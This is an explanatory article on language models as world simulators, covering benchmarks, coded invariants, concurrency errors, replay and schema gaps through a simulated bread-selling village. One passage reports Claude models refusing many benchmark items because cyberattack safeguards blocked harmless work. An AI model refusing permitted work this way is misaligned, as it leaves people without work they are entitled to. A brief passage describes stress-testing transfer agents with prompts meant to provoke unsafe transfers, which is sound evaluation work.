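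The bread sale makes four changes, but the row for four changes may not predict how accurately a model would compute it. The offer states the number of loaves and the price, so the model only has to add and subtract. Many of the tool calls that the models got wrong had side effects, such as a new log entry, that a reader could find only by tracing the code. When models got the state wrong after a call with three or more changes that should have added something new, they left out the addition in 68% to 79% of cases.

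### Correct replies and wrong states

In EnvSimBench, models often gave a correct reply but computed the wrong state. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on samples with one to five changes, between 60% and 100% of the wrong states came with a reply that exactly matched the real reply. In the village, Bob would correctly read "You bought three loaves for 6 coins" while his stored balance stayed at 20. Neither Bob nor a researcher reading the transcript could see the mistake until something later depended on the balance.

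Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 matched far fewer replies, largely because they left out the wrapper the software puts around its messages. Claude matched only 15% of the error replies, although it got the state right every time in those samples. Because exact matching can make a model look much worse than it is, Liu and colleagues compare models by state score.

Some of the errors contradicted information in the prompt. In one sample, the stored record described a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that somebody had already completed it and left the record unchanged. In another, the tool accepted three wildlife sightings, but four models rejected them. Three of those models objected to ordinary latitudes such as 38.75, although the tool had no rule against them. Liu and colleagues think the models relied on what such software usually does. If they are right, invented worlds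 carry an extra risk, because a model acting as game master for a village with an unusual law about bread might follow the custom of most villages instead.

### Values that only execution can supply

Some failures in EnvSimBench were unavoidable. When a tool marks a task as completed, it may also store the exact time, which no model can determine from the code. In one sample, a tool checked a login code and updated five fields. Qwen3.5 identified all five but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off.

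Liu and colleagues examined six models' failures on samples with three or more changes, and found that 23% to 28% of them involved a value that only execution could supply. GPT-5.4 got 48 of these 250 samples right, and about 57 of its 202 failures involved such a value. The table compares three ways of treating those failures to estimate how much they distort the result.

| Treatment of samples with such values | GPT-5.4 | All six models |
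|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as published | 19% | 8–19% |
| Leave them out | 25% | 10–25% |
| Count them all as correct | 42% | 30–42% |

Counting all of them as correct overstates accuracy, because many had other mistakes. In the login sample, the other six models each missed at least one field besides the timestamp. Accuracy on larger changes therefore remains low after the correction.

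The result for one or two changes is less certain because there is no such count for them. In the sample where a task is marked as completed, one of the two changes is a timestamp. If many samples follow that pattern, the drop in accuracy from one change to two may reflect difficulty with timestamps more than difficulty with reasoning.

It is also odd that switching on reasoning helped most of the models so little, because the task amounts to tracing a short program. Other samples may depend on something missing from the prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that their data cannot separate the effects of the number of changes, the tool's logic and values that arise only at run time.

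A designer can avoid the timestamp problem in a village simulation by keeping the simulated time in the state, where the game master can read it. Apart from that problem, EnvSimBench supports the conclusion that models from early 2026 often missed side effects even when given the rules and the state, and that their replies gave little sign of these errors. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's headline claim.

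### Working out the state from the history

In a simulation that runs entirely in prose, the model has to work out the current state from everything that has happened so far, because there is no separate record of it. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 1,632 items from five areas: code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. The model reads the history of an interaction and a final action, then predicts the response. The researchers executed each action to get the correct response. Code grades the predictions where possible, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges the rest.

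GPT-6 Astra came first among 20 models with 49.57%. Grok 4.6 was second with 28.13%, and the other 18 scored between 2.45% and 26.35%. There were 631 items that no model solved.

Saban and colleagues scored refusals as failures because a simulation cannot continue without an answer, so the ranking understates the accuracy of some Claude models. Four of them refused 3,696 requests in total, nearly all because of safeguards against cyberattacks, which can also block harmless work on computer systems. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and passed 45% of those it answered. The 45% is not comparable with the other models' scores, because the items Opus answered may have been easier than the rest.

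Most of the failed answers were well formed. Over half of the failures with a usable answer contained at least one wrong value, and several leading models returned well-formed data at least 99% of the time. In one game, the player had already used up a crafting limit set eleven turns earlier, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next item would be crafted successfully. That prediction was plausible based on the latest action alone.

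Saban and colleagues also sorted the items by how much the final action changes. An entity here is any object or record in the environment.

| Effect of the final action | Items | Mean of 20 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 552 | 43.49% | 76.45% |
| Changes one entity that it names | 33 | 27.12% | 48.48% |
| Changes two or more entities that it names | 59 | 27.54% | 45.76% |
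| Also changes entities that it does not name | 977 | 5.10% | 34.29% |

### What the 5.10% measures

The last row of the table is weak evidence that models can't follow knock-on effects, such as a bakery fire that raises the price of bread across the village. For 953 of the 977 items, the program that generated the item also assigned its label, and the researchers did not measure what the action changed. Nearly all of these items are long synthetic audits, in which the final action requests a detailed report that depends on events throughout the history. The models passed 3.92% of them, compared with 51.88% of the 24 items whose effects the researchers did measure. The second score is higher than the models' score on items where nothing changed.

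The effect of distance is also unclear. Success fell from 42% to 11% when the answer depended on something more than 40 turns back. The gap disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built by the same generating program, but the longest audits had no short counterparts. The data therefore show that the audits are hard, but not whether distance or knock-on effects make them hard.

In one of the audits, the first action gives formulas that depend on a hidden number. Over the next 720 turns, the number changes 49 times and the environment never prints it. The final action asks which of several requests the system should allow. For the first request, GPT-6 Astra calculated the correct value, 89. But Grok 4.6 calculated 262, applied the formulas to it correctly, and reached the wrong decision. One wrong value anywhere in the report fails the item.

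In the village, the equivalent task would be to read 720 turns of trading and then state everyone's balance. A game master that recorded each new balance in a table would avoid this problem, even if a language model did the arithmetic for each sale. The audits are therefore good evidence for typed state, but weaker evidence for coded transition rules.

This ability can change quickly, so the scores of older models shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit on what language models can do. GPT-6 Astra passed 56 of the 76 audits of this type, while the other 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, together passed 0.3% of their attempts.

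GPT-6 Astra failed about a quarter of the items whose answers depended on the last 40 turns. The researchers built each item around a particular difficulty, such as a quota or an expired permission, so the model's error rate in ordinary play is probably lower.

Saban and colleagues work at Patronus AI, which has its own model for simulating environments, the Digital World Model. That model ranked 19th of the 20 with 5.21%, so the test does little to promote it, but the company could still benefit if people believe that general-purpose models are poor simulators. Patronus has released the items, the models' answers and the judge's decisions, so others can check the scoring. The judge and the winning model both come from OpenAI, but the judge was not shown which model had written an answer.

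### Models trained to simulate

The general-purpose models above all worked from a prompt. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's next response. They recorded GPT-4o acting in several environments and used 40,000 recorded sessions for each of three environments with fixed rules and 70,000 for WebShop, an online shop. For StableToolBench, a collection of software tools, they used 160,000 single exchanges from a public dataset.

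| Environment | Best prompted model, with three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (school science) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. This is harsh in TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state, and in StableToolBench, where the trained model's answers scored 79% on a measure of word overlap with the real responses.

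The two scores near 100%, both from small models, are the best evidence that language models can be suited to simulating a world. In the environments with fixed rules, accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 sessions, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters captured most of the rules. In ALFWorld, agents' success rates inside the simulator stayed close to those in the real environment when the rooms had unfamiliar layouts.

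Li and colleagues then tested whole sessions by replaying the actions an agent took in simulation in the real environment, as Long and colleagues later did with Trace2Env. Li's group divided the success rate on replay by the same agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. With the Qwen simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The main difficulty in WebShop was simulating search results. When a session began with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

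The ratio can be close to 1 even when some successes in the simulator fail on replay. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo completed 50% of its tasks in the simulator but only 36.6% on replay, so at least a quarter of its simulated successes were not real. Counting successes in the simulator would therefore have overestimated the agent. The ratio was still 0.99 because GPT-4-turbo also completes about 37% of the tasks in the real environment.

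Trained simulators also depend on the behaviour in their training data. The training recordings came from GPT-4o, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which acts less purposefully, had a ratio of only 0.70 in SciWorld. In a smaller experiment, adding recordings of other agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75. This dependence is a problem for AI safety research, which looks for unusual behaviour, because a simulator trained on ordinary sessions is likely to be least accurate when an agent does something unusual.

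Training a model on recordings of real software makes sense when that software is slow, expensive or risky to use. An invented village has no such software, and a designer who coded the village to produce recordings would already have an exact simulator.

### Why the scores differ so much

The highest score in *From Word to World* is four times the highest score of a prompted model on the state-changing samples of EnvSimBench. The two results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways.

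| Test | What the model sees | What has to be right | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteSized32-State-Prediction | True state, usually with written rules | Next state | 59.9% (GPT-4, when something changes) |
| EnvSimBench | True state and the tool's code | Next state | 31% (trained model) and 25% (best prompted model, Qwen3.5 with reasoning), when something changes |
| GlobeBench | History | Next response | 49.57% (GPT-6 Astra) |
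| *From Word to World* | History, plus the full starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld | Next response | 99.9% (trained model, ALFWorld) |

Familiarity with the environment probably matters most. Li and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same environment. Liu and colleagues trained a small simulator on 6,230 samples that excluded all 167 systems in the test. It got 27% of the state-changing samples right, slightly more than any of the seven larger models, but only 2% of those with five changes. A version trained only on state-changing samples reached 31%, but it never gave the right reply when nothing should change. Training on other systems helped both versions much less than training on the same environment seems to have helped the models in *From Word to World*. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was specially trained to simulate environments for agents, scored 14.46% on GlobeBench.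 The test did not include its developers' original model, so the effect of that training is unknown.

*From Word to World* also scores responses, not a stored state. In EnvSimBench, GLM-5 matched 82% of the responses on state-changing samples but only 21% of the states. A model that gives 99.9% correct responses may therefore be less accurate about the hidden state. But later responses depend on earlier changes, so serious errors should eventually show. The replays suggest that few serious errors appeared in ALFWorld.

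Finally, the tests differ in their mix of items. Recorded sessions include many routine steps, such as walking to a cupboard and looking inside. Half of EnvSimBench's samples are actions with three to six changes, and all of GlobeBench's items were designed to be difficult. A simulated village in which most people talk, walk and occasionally buy bread would fall in between.

Even 99.9% accuracy per step may not be enough for a long run. The exact ALFWorld score was 99.87%, which gives a 72% chance of 250 correct steps in a row if errors are independent. Household tasks are much shorter than 250 steps, but a market simulation may not be.

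None of the four tests measures how often a current model gets a simple sale wrong when it can see everyone's balances. The perfect score in Simulation Streams' game of catch doesn't measure this either, because it concerned whether characters acted consistently, not whether a model updated a ledger correctly. A designer could measure the error rate by giving the intended game master thousands of sales and checking the results. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough for the 250-step run discussed earlier, the model would have to get about 7,000 sales right in a row. The designer would also need a program that computes the correct result of each sale, and that program could run the market itself. This check isn't possible for actions that nobody can write a rule for, such as shaming a neighbour.

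## Which guarantees code provides: conservation, legality and invariants

Testing a model on thousands of sales can only show that its error rate is probably low. With code, a programmer can prove that no rule can break a property such as "nobody has fewer than zero coins", and the property then holds at every step of every run, however bad the model's proposals are. The proof covers only the properties someone has written down, and only changes that go through the rules.

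### The induction proof

The standard argument appears in Abel, Chapman and Demaine's *Lecture 04* (2024), notes for an MIT course on mathematics for computer science. A state machine consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a list of the transitions allowed from each state. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed transitions leads to it. Let P be a property that each state either has or lacks, and suppose that two conditions hold:

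1. The starting state has P.
2. Whenever a state s has P and the rules allow a transition from s to t, t also has P.

Then every reachable state has P. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. After zero steps, the world is in its starting state, which has P by the first condition. Suppose that every state reachable in n steps has P. Any state t reachable in n + 1 steps follows from some state s, reachable in n steps, by an allowed transition. Since s has P, t also has P by the second condition.

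A state may have many possible transitions, and the proof holds whether a language model, a dice roll or a hostile player chooses among them. If code rejects a proposed transition, the state doesn't change, so it still satisfies P. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the model's error rate.

Abel and colleagues use the method to show that a sliding-tile puzzle has no solution. Its eight numbered tiles start in order, except that the 7 and 8 are swapped. Read row by row, the tiles have one pair in the wrong order. Every slide changes the number of such pairs by an even number or not at all, so it stays odd. The solved position has no such pairs, so no sequence of moves can reach it. Likewise, if every rule in the village preserves the total of 24 coins, no sequence of proposals can raise the total to 30.

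The second condition has to cover every way of changing the state. If a model can edit the database directly, or a maintenance script adds money to empty purses, those edits are transitions too, and the proof fails unless they preserve P.

### Proving the bread sale safe

Suppose the village's only rule is a sale in which a seller x gives a buyer y a number of loaves q for a total price of p coins. Code allows the sale only if

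- x and y are different people,
- q and p are whole numbers, with q at least 1 and p at least 0,
- x has at least q loaves, and
- y has at least p coins.

It then makes all four edits together. If the two people start with cₓ and c_y coins, they end with

cₓ' = cₓ + p and c_y' = c_y − p

The p cancels when the buyer's and seller's new balances are added, and nobody else's purse changes, so the total stays the same. The buyer's balance can't fall below zero because c_y is at least p, and the seller's can't because p is not negative. The same reasoning covers the loaves. By induction, the village always has 24 coins and nobody has a negative balance.

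Writing out the proof also shows why each precondition is needed. Without the rule against negative prices, a model could propose that Bob buy a loaf from Alice for −6 coins. The check that Bob has at least −6 coins would pass, and code would take 6 coins from Alice, who has only 4. The total would still be 24, but Alice would have −2. The rule that x and y must differ prevents Alice from gaining coins by selling bread to herself. Without it, a program that read both balances before writing either could write her balance minus the price, then overwrite it with her balance plus the price.

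### Sources and sinks

Most simulated villages also bake, eat and pay taxes, so their totals have to change. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, gives a definition of conservation that allows for this. The paper describes software that lets a language model move cryptocurrency on its owner's behalf. A conservation class K is a set of accounts whose total may change only in declared ways. For each transition τ,

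total after = total before − ε(τ) + δ(τ)

where ε is a fee that leaves the class and δ is the amount that the transition creates, or destroys if δ is negative.

| Event | Class | Fee ε | Created or destroyed δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sells Bob 3 loaves for 6 coins | Coins | 0 | 0 |
| The same sale, with a 1-coin toll paid to a distant king | Coins | 1 | 0 |
| Alice bakes 12 loaves | Loaves | 0 | +12 |
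| Bob eats a loaf | Loaves | 0 | −1 |

The values depend on which accounts belong to the class. If the toll goes to a village treasury that is in the class, the fee is 0. Yin's example is a currency that moves between two blockchains. One chain locks or destroys the coins and the other creates the same number, so each chain's total changes but the overall total doesn't. A cart that carries 5 loaves to the next village works the same way. A check on both villages together would catch a cart that unloads more bread than it took on, as long as the cart has its own account while on the road.

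Declaring a source doesn't limit how much comes out of it. If a model outputs an action in which Alice bakes 1,000 loaves, the equation still balances, with δ = 1,000. The baking rule needs its own precondition, such as having a unit of flour to use up for each loaf.

Yin stores every balance as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, so about 54.33 digital dollars is stored as 54,331,159. This avoids the rounding errors that occur when computers store most decimal fractions, which could slowly change a total that the rules are supposed to conserve. Whole numbers require a rule for remainders, such as who gets the tenth coin when three heirs split 10 equally.

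### Two promises from one purse

Suppose Bob holds 20 coins and promises 14 to Alice and 12 to Carol at the same moment. The code checks each payment separately against his balance and approves both, although they total 26. The result then depends on how the program records the changes.

| What code does after approving both payments | Bob ends with | Alice and Carol receive | Change in all coins |
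|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts both | −6 | 26 | 0 |
| Subtracts both, then raises Bob's balance to zero | 0 | 26 | +6 |
| Computes each new balance from the original 20, and writes Carol's last | 8 | 26 | +14 |

In the first row, the total is correct, but Bob has spent coins he didn't have. In the second row, a programmer tries to fix this by clamping the balance at zero. This enforces the invariant that no balance is negative, but it breaks conservation by adding 6 coins to the total.

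Database engineers call the error in the third row a lost update. The payment to Alice sets Bob's balance to 6, and the payment to Carol overwrites it with 8, so the first deduction disappears. *Position* (2026), which argues that multi-agent systems should borrow database remedies, describes the same failure in teams of coding agents that edit shared files. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

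The induction proof still holds, but it covers only a payment that checks the purse and changes it in a single step. Here both checks run before either change, so the proof doesn't apply. *Computation and State Machines* (2016), by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes this as a common source of errors in programs that do several things at once, because the programmer thinks of an operation as one step but the machine carries it out as several.

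A large simulation can avoid the problem without processing every change one at a time. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) shows that operations can safely run without waiting for one another if separate changes, each valid on its own, always give a valid state when combined. Ten people can give Bob coins at once, because additions can't push his balance below zero. Two withdrawals that are each valid on their own can overdraw it together, so they need coordination. In the village, code only has to queue payments from the same purse.

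### Sequential commits, joint checks and rationing

The simplest fix is to finish one payment before checking the next. If Alice's comes first, Bob has 6 coins left and the payment to Carol fails. If Carol's comes first, Bob has 8 left and Alice gets nothing. The order of payments is therefore one of the simulation's rules. A program that always handles agents alphabetically would favour Alice in every such conflict, and a researcher might wrongly attribute her wealth to skill.

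A joint check adds up everything Bob has promised in a round and, because 26 is more than 20, rejects both payments or asks him to choose. This check is still necessary when a single component does all the writing. In Orchestrated Reality, where the model proposes edits and code validates them, one component gathers each turn's proposals and commits them together. Huang and colleagues conclude that this prevents races. It prevents two writers from overwriting each other, but Bob would still overspend if one batch contained both of his payments and code tested each against his opening balance.

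Rationing gives everyone a share. If the shares were proportional to the promises and rounded to whole coins, Alice would get 11 and Carol 9. This suits claims on a shared stock, such as requests for fish in the GovSim simulations, but it suits purchases less well, because Alice agreed to sell for 14 coins, not 11. Yin's software rejects any transfer that exceeds the balance rather than reducing it, because the owner would not have seen or approved the smaller transfer.

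When a payment is promised before it is made, code can set the money aside. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents do on a computer. The system reserves the cost of each action before the action runs, and a new reservation cannot exceed the balance minus everything already reserved. Once Bob has reserved 14 coins for Alice, only 6 are free, so the reservation of 12 for Carol fails.

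Reservations also show why a true property can be hard to prove. Bob's balance never falls below zero under this scheme, but induction on that property alone fails. If he had 5 coins and had reserved 8, his balance would not be negative, but paying out the reservation would take it to −3. The rules never lead to that state, but the proof has to rule it out. It can do so by proving the stronger property that the reserved amount is never negative and never exceeds the balance. Each rule preserves this property, which implies that the balance is at least zero. Lamport calls such a property an inductive invariant. Abel and colleagues describe finding one as "a bit of an art".

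### Slow decisions and stale prices

Language models make these conflicts more likely because they are slow. Khan divides an agent's action into reading the shared state, generating a decision, and writing the result. Generation can take seconds or minutes, and other agents may change the state in the meantime. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated information in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the task. Khan designed the two extreme tasks to produce those results, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is elsewhere.

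One remedy is to lock the records until the agent has finished. This multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another is to let all the agents work and check, just before each one writes, that what it read is still true. This used about 8% more tokens on one task, with no clear increase on the others. *CoAgent* (2026) refines this check by having the agent judge whether a change matters to its plan and redo only the affected actions.

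Checking the purse's balance just before a sale is enough to keep the sale legal, and it takes almost no time. But the buyer's reasons may still be out of date. Bob may have decided to buy from Alice before Carol cut her price, and the sale is still legal. Real shoppers also act on old prices, so a designer may want to allow this. The delay should then depend on how news travels in the simulated village, not on how busy the model provider's servers are.

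### Replay, branching and the Markov property

If every change passes through code, the program can log the changes in order as e₁, e₂ and so on. It can then recover any past state by applying them again to the starting state:

sₙ = apply(… apply(apply(s₀, e₁), e₂) …, eₙ)

Code can rebuild Bob's balance as of day 40 from only the starting balances and the log up to that day. It doesn't have to call a language model, because the log already holds the result of every decision.

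Running the simulation itself again does involve the agents' decisions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent acts afresh, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter fixes the responses it receives. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what an exact replay of a multi-agent run requires:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
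- The code between model calls always gives the same result for the same input.
- The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state.
- The replay checks that each recorded result belongs to the current request and to this point in the run.

The scheduling decisions matter because Bob's coins go to whichever payment the code handled first. Checking the position in the run matters when Alice makes the same offer on two days and Bob's model accepts one and refuses the other. The two requests to Bob's model might be identical, so their wording alone would not show which reply to use.

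The second requirement is easy to break by accident, for example with a rule that reads the computer's clock. *The Log is the Agent* tells programmers to take times and random values from the recorded events, but nothing enforces this during the first run. The mistake appears only when a replay differs from the log.

The same log lets a researcher branch a run. To test a bread tax from day 40, the researcher restores two copies of that day's state, adds the tax to one, and runs both. If a run has 200 steps and the change comes at step 150, the system in *The Log is the Agent* reuses the recorded model replies from before the change and calls the model only for new ones. Both branches have the same past, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance after the split.

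For auditing, that system also records what caused each event and where each new object came from. In a demonstration with 671 events and 103 model calls, a reader can trace a sentence in an investment memo back to the model call that produced the claim.

Replay and branching are simplest when the world has the Markov property, meaning that only the stored state and the action affect what happens next. Huang and colleagues write that their system has this property "by construction", which is true only as long as the model's prompt contains nothing except the current action and material from the files. In a village of language-model agents, the state also includes the agents' memories. A researcher who saves the agents' money but not their memories cannot restore their plans for using it.

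### Legal changes that are still wrong

Suppose Bob agrees to buy a loaf for 3 coins and the model enters a price of 5. Like the mispriced sale in the first section, this one is legal and conserves coins, so no invariant in this section would detect the error. If the model made this mistake in 100 sales, sellers would end up with 200 coins that belong to buyers, and recorded prices would be two-thirds too high.

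Yin proves execution fidelity, which means that either nothing happens or exactly the transaction that the software displayed happens, once. The paper says explicitly that the proof does not cover whether that transaction is what the owner asked for. A person can usually tell by looking at the preview. When an agent acts unattended, the software checks only that it has permission to make transfers, so a request to send one unit could become a transfer of ten and still go through. A village simulation could show the structured sale to both agents before committing it, which would catch the wrong price if Bob's model flagged the difference between 5 and 3.

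A correct action can also happen twice. When Yin used the software, it wrongly reported that a swap of 200 digital dollars had failed, and a retry swapped another 200. Both swaps were legal. The same thing would happen in the village if the game master recorded a sale, got no reply and sent it again. Giving each action a unique number lets code detect and ignore the second copy.

Legal steps can also lead to a result that nobody wanted. Carol might sell her oven to buy a mill, then find that someone else has already bought it. Yin's guarantee applies to each step separately, so a plan may stop halfway.

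Other faults occur because nobody wrote a rule to prevent them. Bailis and colleagues note that their method protects only the invariants a programmer has supplied. A rule that let Alice take coins from Bob's purse without his consent would conserve coins and keep every balance above zero, but it would permit theft. A validator that rejects every change would preserve every invariant, but only because the state would never change.

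The code may also fail to match the rule in the proof. Yin's software was supposed to act only after a confirmation. Some clients sent the answer "false" as text, which the software took as confirmation because Python treats any non-empty text as true. Khan addresses this with a program verifier, which checks a proof against the code itself. The three systems he verified still depend on a few assumptions, including that the standard locking library works.

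The effect of such checks depends on what the model tries to do. Yin gave several models 60 prompts designed to provoke unsafe transfers. Claude handled 81.7% of the prompts acceptably with all the safeguards and 10.2% without them. The difference was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (60.0% and 56.7%), because that model declined most of the risky actions by itself. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since the test without safeguards recorded only whether the model's first response called for a transfer. Switching off the balance check alone changed the scores by less than 4 points, partly because the agents looked up the balances anyway. A guarantee against overspending is most useful when agents often try to overspend, or when a run is so long that a rare attempt becomes likely.

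### When the text contradicts the ledger

A ledger can be correct while the text that agents read is wrong. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, calls a closely related failure satisfiable drift, in which the system's record of its commitments is consistent but its answer violates one of them. For example, an assistant records that Bob is not free on Tuesday and then schedules him for Tuesday, and a program that checks only the record does not detect the error.

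Kawada tested four open-weight models on 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and logic grids. Each puzzle lasted 4 to 10 turns, and each turn added one to three constraints. A model extracted the constraints into a ledger, and a solver checked whether they could all be true together and whether the latest answer satisfied them. The most successful method gave the model up to two more attempts after a failed check, and models using it answered between 30% and 69% of turns correctly. Satisfiable drift accounted for 98% to 100% of the remaining errors.

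The benchmark's design partly explains that share. Its generator accepted only constraints that could all hold at once, so a faithful ledger could never contradict itself. Kawada describes the errors as forgetting, but some may be failures to solve the puzzle, since the model had to find an arrangement that satisfied every constraint. Seating eight people around a table this way is much harder than stating Bob's balance. The models were also fairly small, with at most 120 billion parameters.

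The experiment shows that storing commitments correctly doesn't make a model's answers consistent with them. Putting the ledger in the prompt, without checks or retries, changed accuracy by between −3 and +2.5 percentage points. Detecting a conflict didn't always help either. When a model retried after contradicting the ledger, its new answer was right only 4% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 33% for gpt-oss-20b. The feedback didn't say which commitment the answer had broken, and more specific feedback might work better.

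A simulation therefore needs a separate check that compares the narration with the state. For balances, code can prevent a mismatch by inserting the number into the text itself, so that Bob always reads "You have 14 coins" when the ledger lists 14. It can also search the model's prose for amounts and compare them with the ledger. Neither method would catch narration that wrongly describes Bob as rich enough to buy the bakery, because code would first have to interpret what that implies about his balance.

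## What typed state and fixed rules leave out

Code can compare a story with the stored state only where the state has an entry. A village database may list everyone's coins and loaves but have no field for Bob's promise to mend Alice's roof, even though that promise could determine whether she sells him bread. Such gaps are the main objection to coded worlds, and Concordia's designers make the same objection to classical agent-based models. How much is lost depends on what the simulation is for, and a designer can recover some of it.

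### Three effects for any sentence

A classic text adventure has a routine for each command. Góngora and colleagues instead program a few general effects, which they call world-state transformations. Their game has three:

- An item moves between the player and the current location, or between the player and another character.
- A blocked location becomes reachable.
- The player moves to another location.

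On each turn, a language model reads a description of the stored world and whatever the player has typed, then lists the effects that should follow. Code checks each proposed effect and carries out those that pass. If *u* is the player's sentence and *m* is the model's reading of it, then

(τ₁, …, τₖ) = m(s, u) and s' = τₖ(… τ₁(s) …)

where each τ is one transformation. A player who writes "I bribe the guard with my apple and slip past him" needs no routine for bribery. The model can propose giving the apple to the guard, unblocking the passage and moving the player. But the guard will not remember the bribe, because none of the three effects can change his attitude.

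### Eight players, two scenarios

Eight people tried the system, four in English and four in Spanish. In each language, two played with Gemini 1.5 Flash and two with Llama 3 70B. Everyone played both scenarios.

In the first, a girl called Emma has to bring her pet turtle into the kitchen. The turtle is in a locked garden, and she can break the lock with a heavy grey hammer or get the key from her mother, Laura. In the second, a South American cowboy called Venancio has to reach a prisoner. He must put out a wall of fire by summoning a wave of water, then solve a riddle that seals the cell.

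All eight players finished both scenarios, and some found solutions that nobody had planned. One player reached the garden through a window mentioned only in the kitchen's written description. The second transformation makes a location reachable without specifying how, so the player could use the window instead of a key.

Góngora and colleagues suggest that transformations encourage creative play, but their pilot can't show this because nobody played a version with a parser or with a language model alone. Finishing was also a lenient test, since two players opened the cell with wrong answers to the riddle.

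### Where 38 errors came from

The researchers examined every turn and tagged 38 errors, 26 of them in the first scenario. Eighteen errors occurred with Gemini and 20 with Llama, but there were too few sessions to rank the models. The researchers attributed 30 errors to the language model and 8 to the coded world. The table instead sorts the errors by what would have to change to prevent them.

| What happened | Errors | Where the problem lay |
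|---|---|---|
| The model called the turtle by its nickname, and code rejected the move | 15 | Model, and a schema without nicknames |
| The player wanted to walk somewhere before putting an item down | 7 | Rules |
| The model misjudged whether or where the player moved | 7 | Model |
| The player took "the other hammer" | 1 | Schema |
| The player used an improvised item | 1 | Schema |
| The player tried to summon the wave with a guitar | 1 | Model |
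| The model accepted a wrong answer to the riddle | 2 | Model, and rules that did not check the answer |
| The model unblocked a place that was already open | 2 | Model |
| Other errors about blocked places | 2 | Not specified |

The code rejected the improvised item because the designers had not declared such an object in the schema, the list of things the state can hold. The player who took "the other hammer" was referring to something earlier in the game, but the system keeps only the structured state from one turn to the next. A written description included the turtle's nickname, but the code recognised only the official name. A field for alternative names could have prevented the most common error in the pilot.

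The seven ordering errors came from the rules. The code always moved items first, then unblocked places, then moved the player. If Emma walked to the kitchen and put the turtle down there, the code tried to put it down before she arrived. The state had a field for everything involved, so adding more fields would not have helped. Góngora and colleagues propose a planner that chooses the order.

The guitar, by contrast, failed because the model proposed no change, not because the code refused the attempt. A human game master might have made the same decision. Venancio's description included the power to summon a wave but not the method, and the game already had an effect for opening the way past the fire. With the riddle, the model had the correct answer in its prompt and still accepted wrong ones. Code could compare the player's answer with the correct one, but an exact comparison would also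 reject correct answers worded differently.

The schema probably leaves out more than these counts show. Players also chatted with Laura, and the game kept no record of what they said. The missing record would count as an error only if a player later relied on something from the chat.

### A finger on the wrong hand

Details outside the schema can also change without anyone proposing a change. In Orchestrated Reality, the narration switched a character's missing finger between the left and right hands over a 24-turn session. The validator couldn't catch this because the state had no field for the finger. Huang and colleagues expect the same problem with details such as a scar or a tone of voice. They suggest either a richer schema or a separate check on the narration.

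A richer schema would specify which hand the model should describe, but narration can contradict even a correct ledger, as the answers in Kawada's puzzles did. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) reports such contradictions in stories based on films, where the narrator works with a ledger of established facts. In a story based on *Alien*, the ledger placed Dallas on the bridge. The narrator put him in a doorway, said he was not on the bridge, and never explained how he had moved. In another story, an inflated raft later appeared deflated. Conflicts with the ledger were the most common type of failure.

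A designer can safely leave out only details that affect no decision and no measurement. The missing finger would not matter in a study of bread prices, but it would in a detective story whose witness remembers the thief's left hand.

### The cost of another variable

Adding a field for every detail takes a lot of work because each new field may require changes to existing rules. *STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes new actions during play. If a player breaks a bucket, the system may add a "broken" attribute to the bucket. The existing action for filling the bucket with water should then fail, so the system uses a model to check whether the new attribute matters to each existing action that involves the bucket.

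If an object takes part in *m* actions and gains *k* attributes, there are k × m questions about whether an attribute affects an action. The attributes can also interact. An object with *k* on/off attributes has 2ᵏ possible combinations, which for 20 attributes is more than a million, too many to test by hand.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to turn 90 new actions into code. About 80% became working code that a player could eventually use, and about 60% did what a person would expect, according to the researchers' own reading of the code. Many failures involved things the game could not represent. For example, rooms could not have attributes, so lighting up a forest with a flashlight had no proper effect. A newer model would probably write better code, but it would still have to handle the same number of interactions. Extra fields also give a model more to update, and the models in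 EnvSimBench generally became less accurate as the number of changes grew.

Another option is to let the model choose the fields. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulations based on novels. For example, a detective may get a field for investigative habits and a Victorian orphan one for social position. A model also updates the fields, and it keeps weak evidence in a separate record so that a single scene does not change a character's personality.

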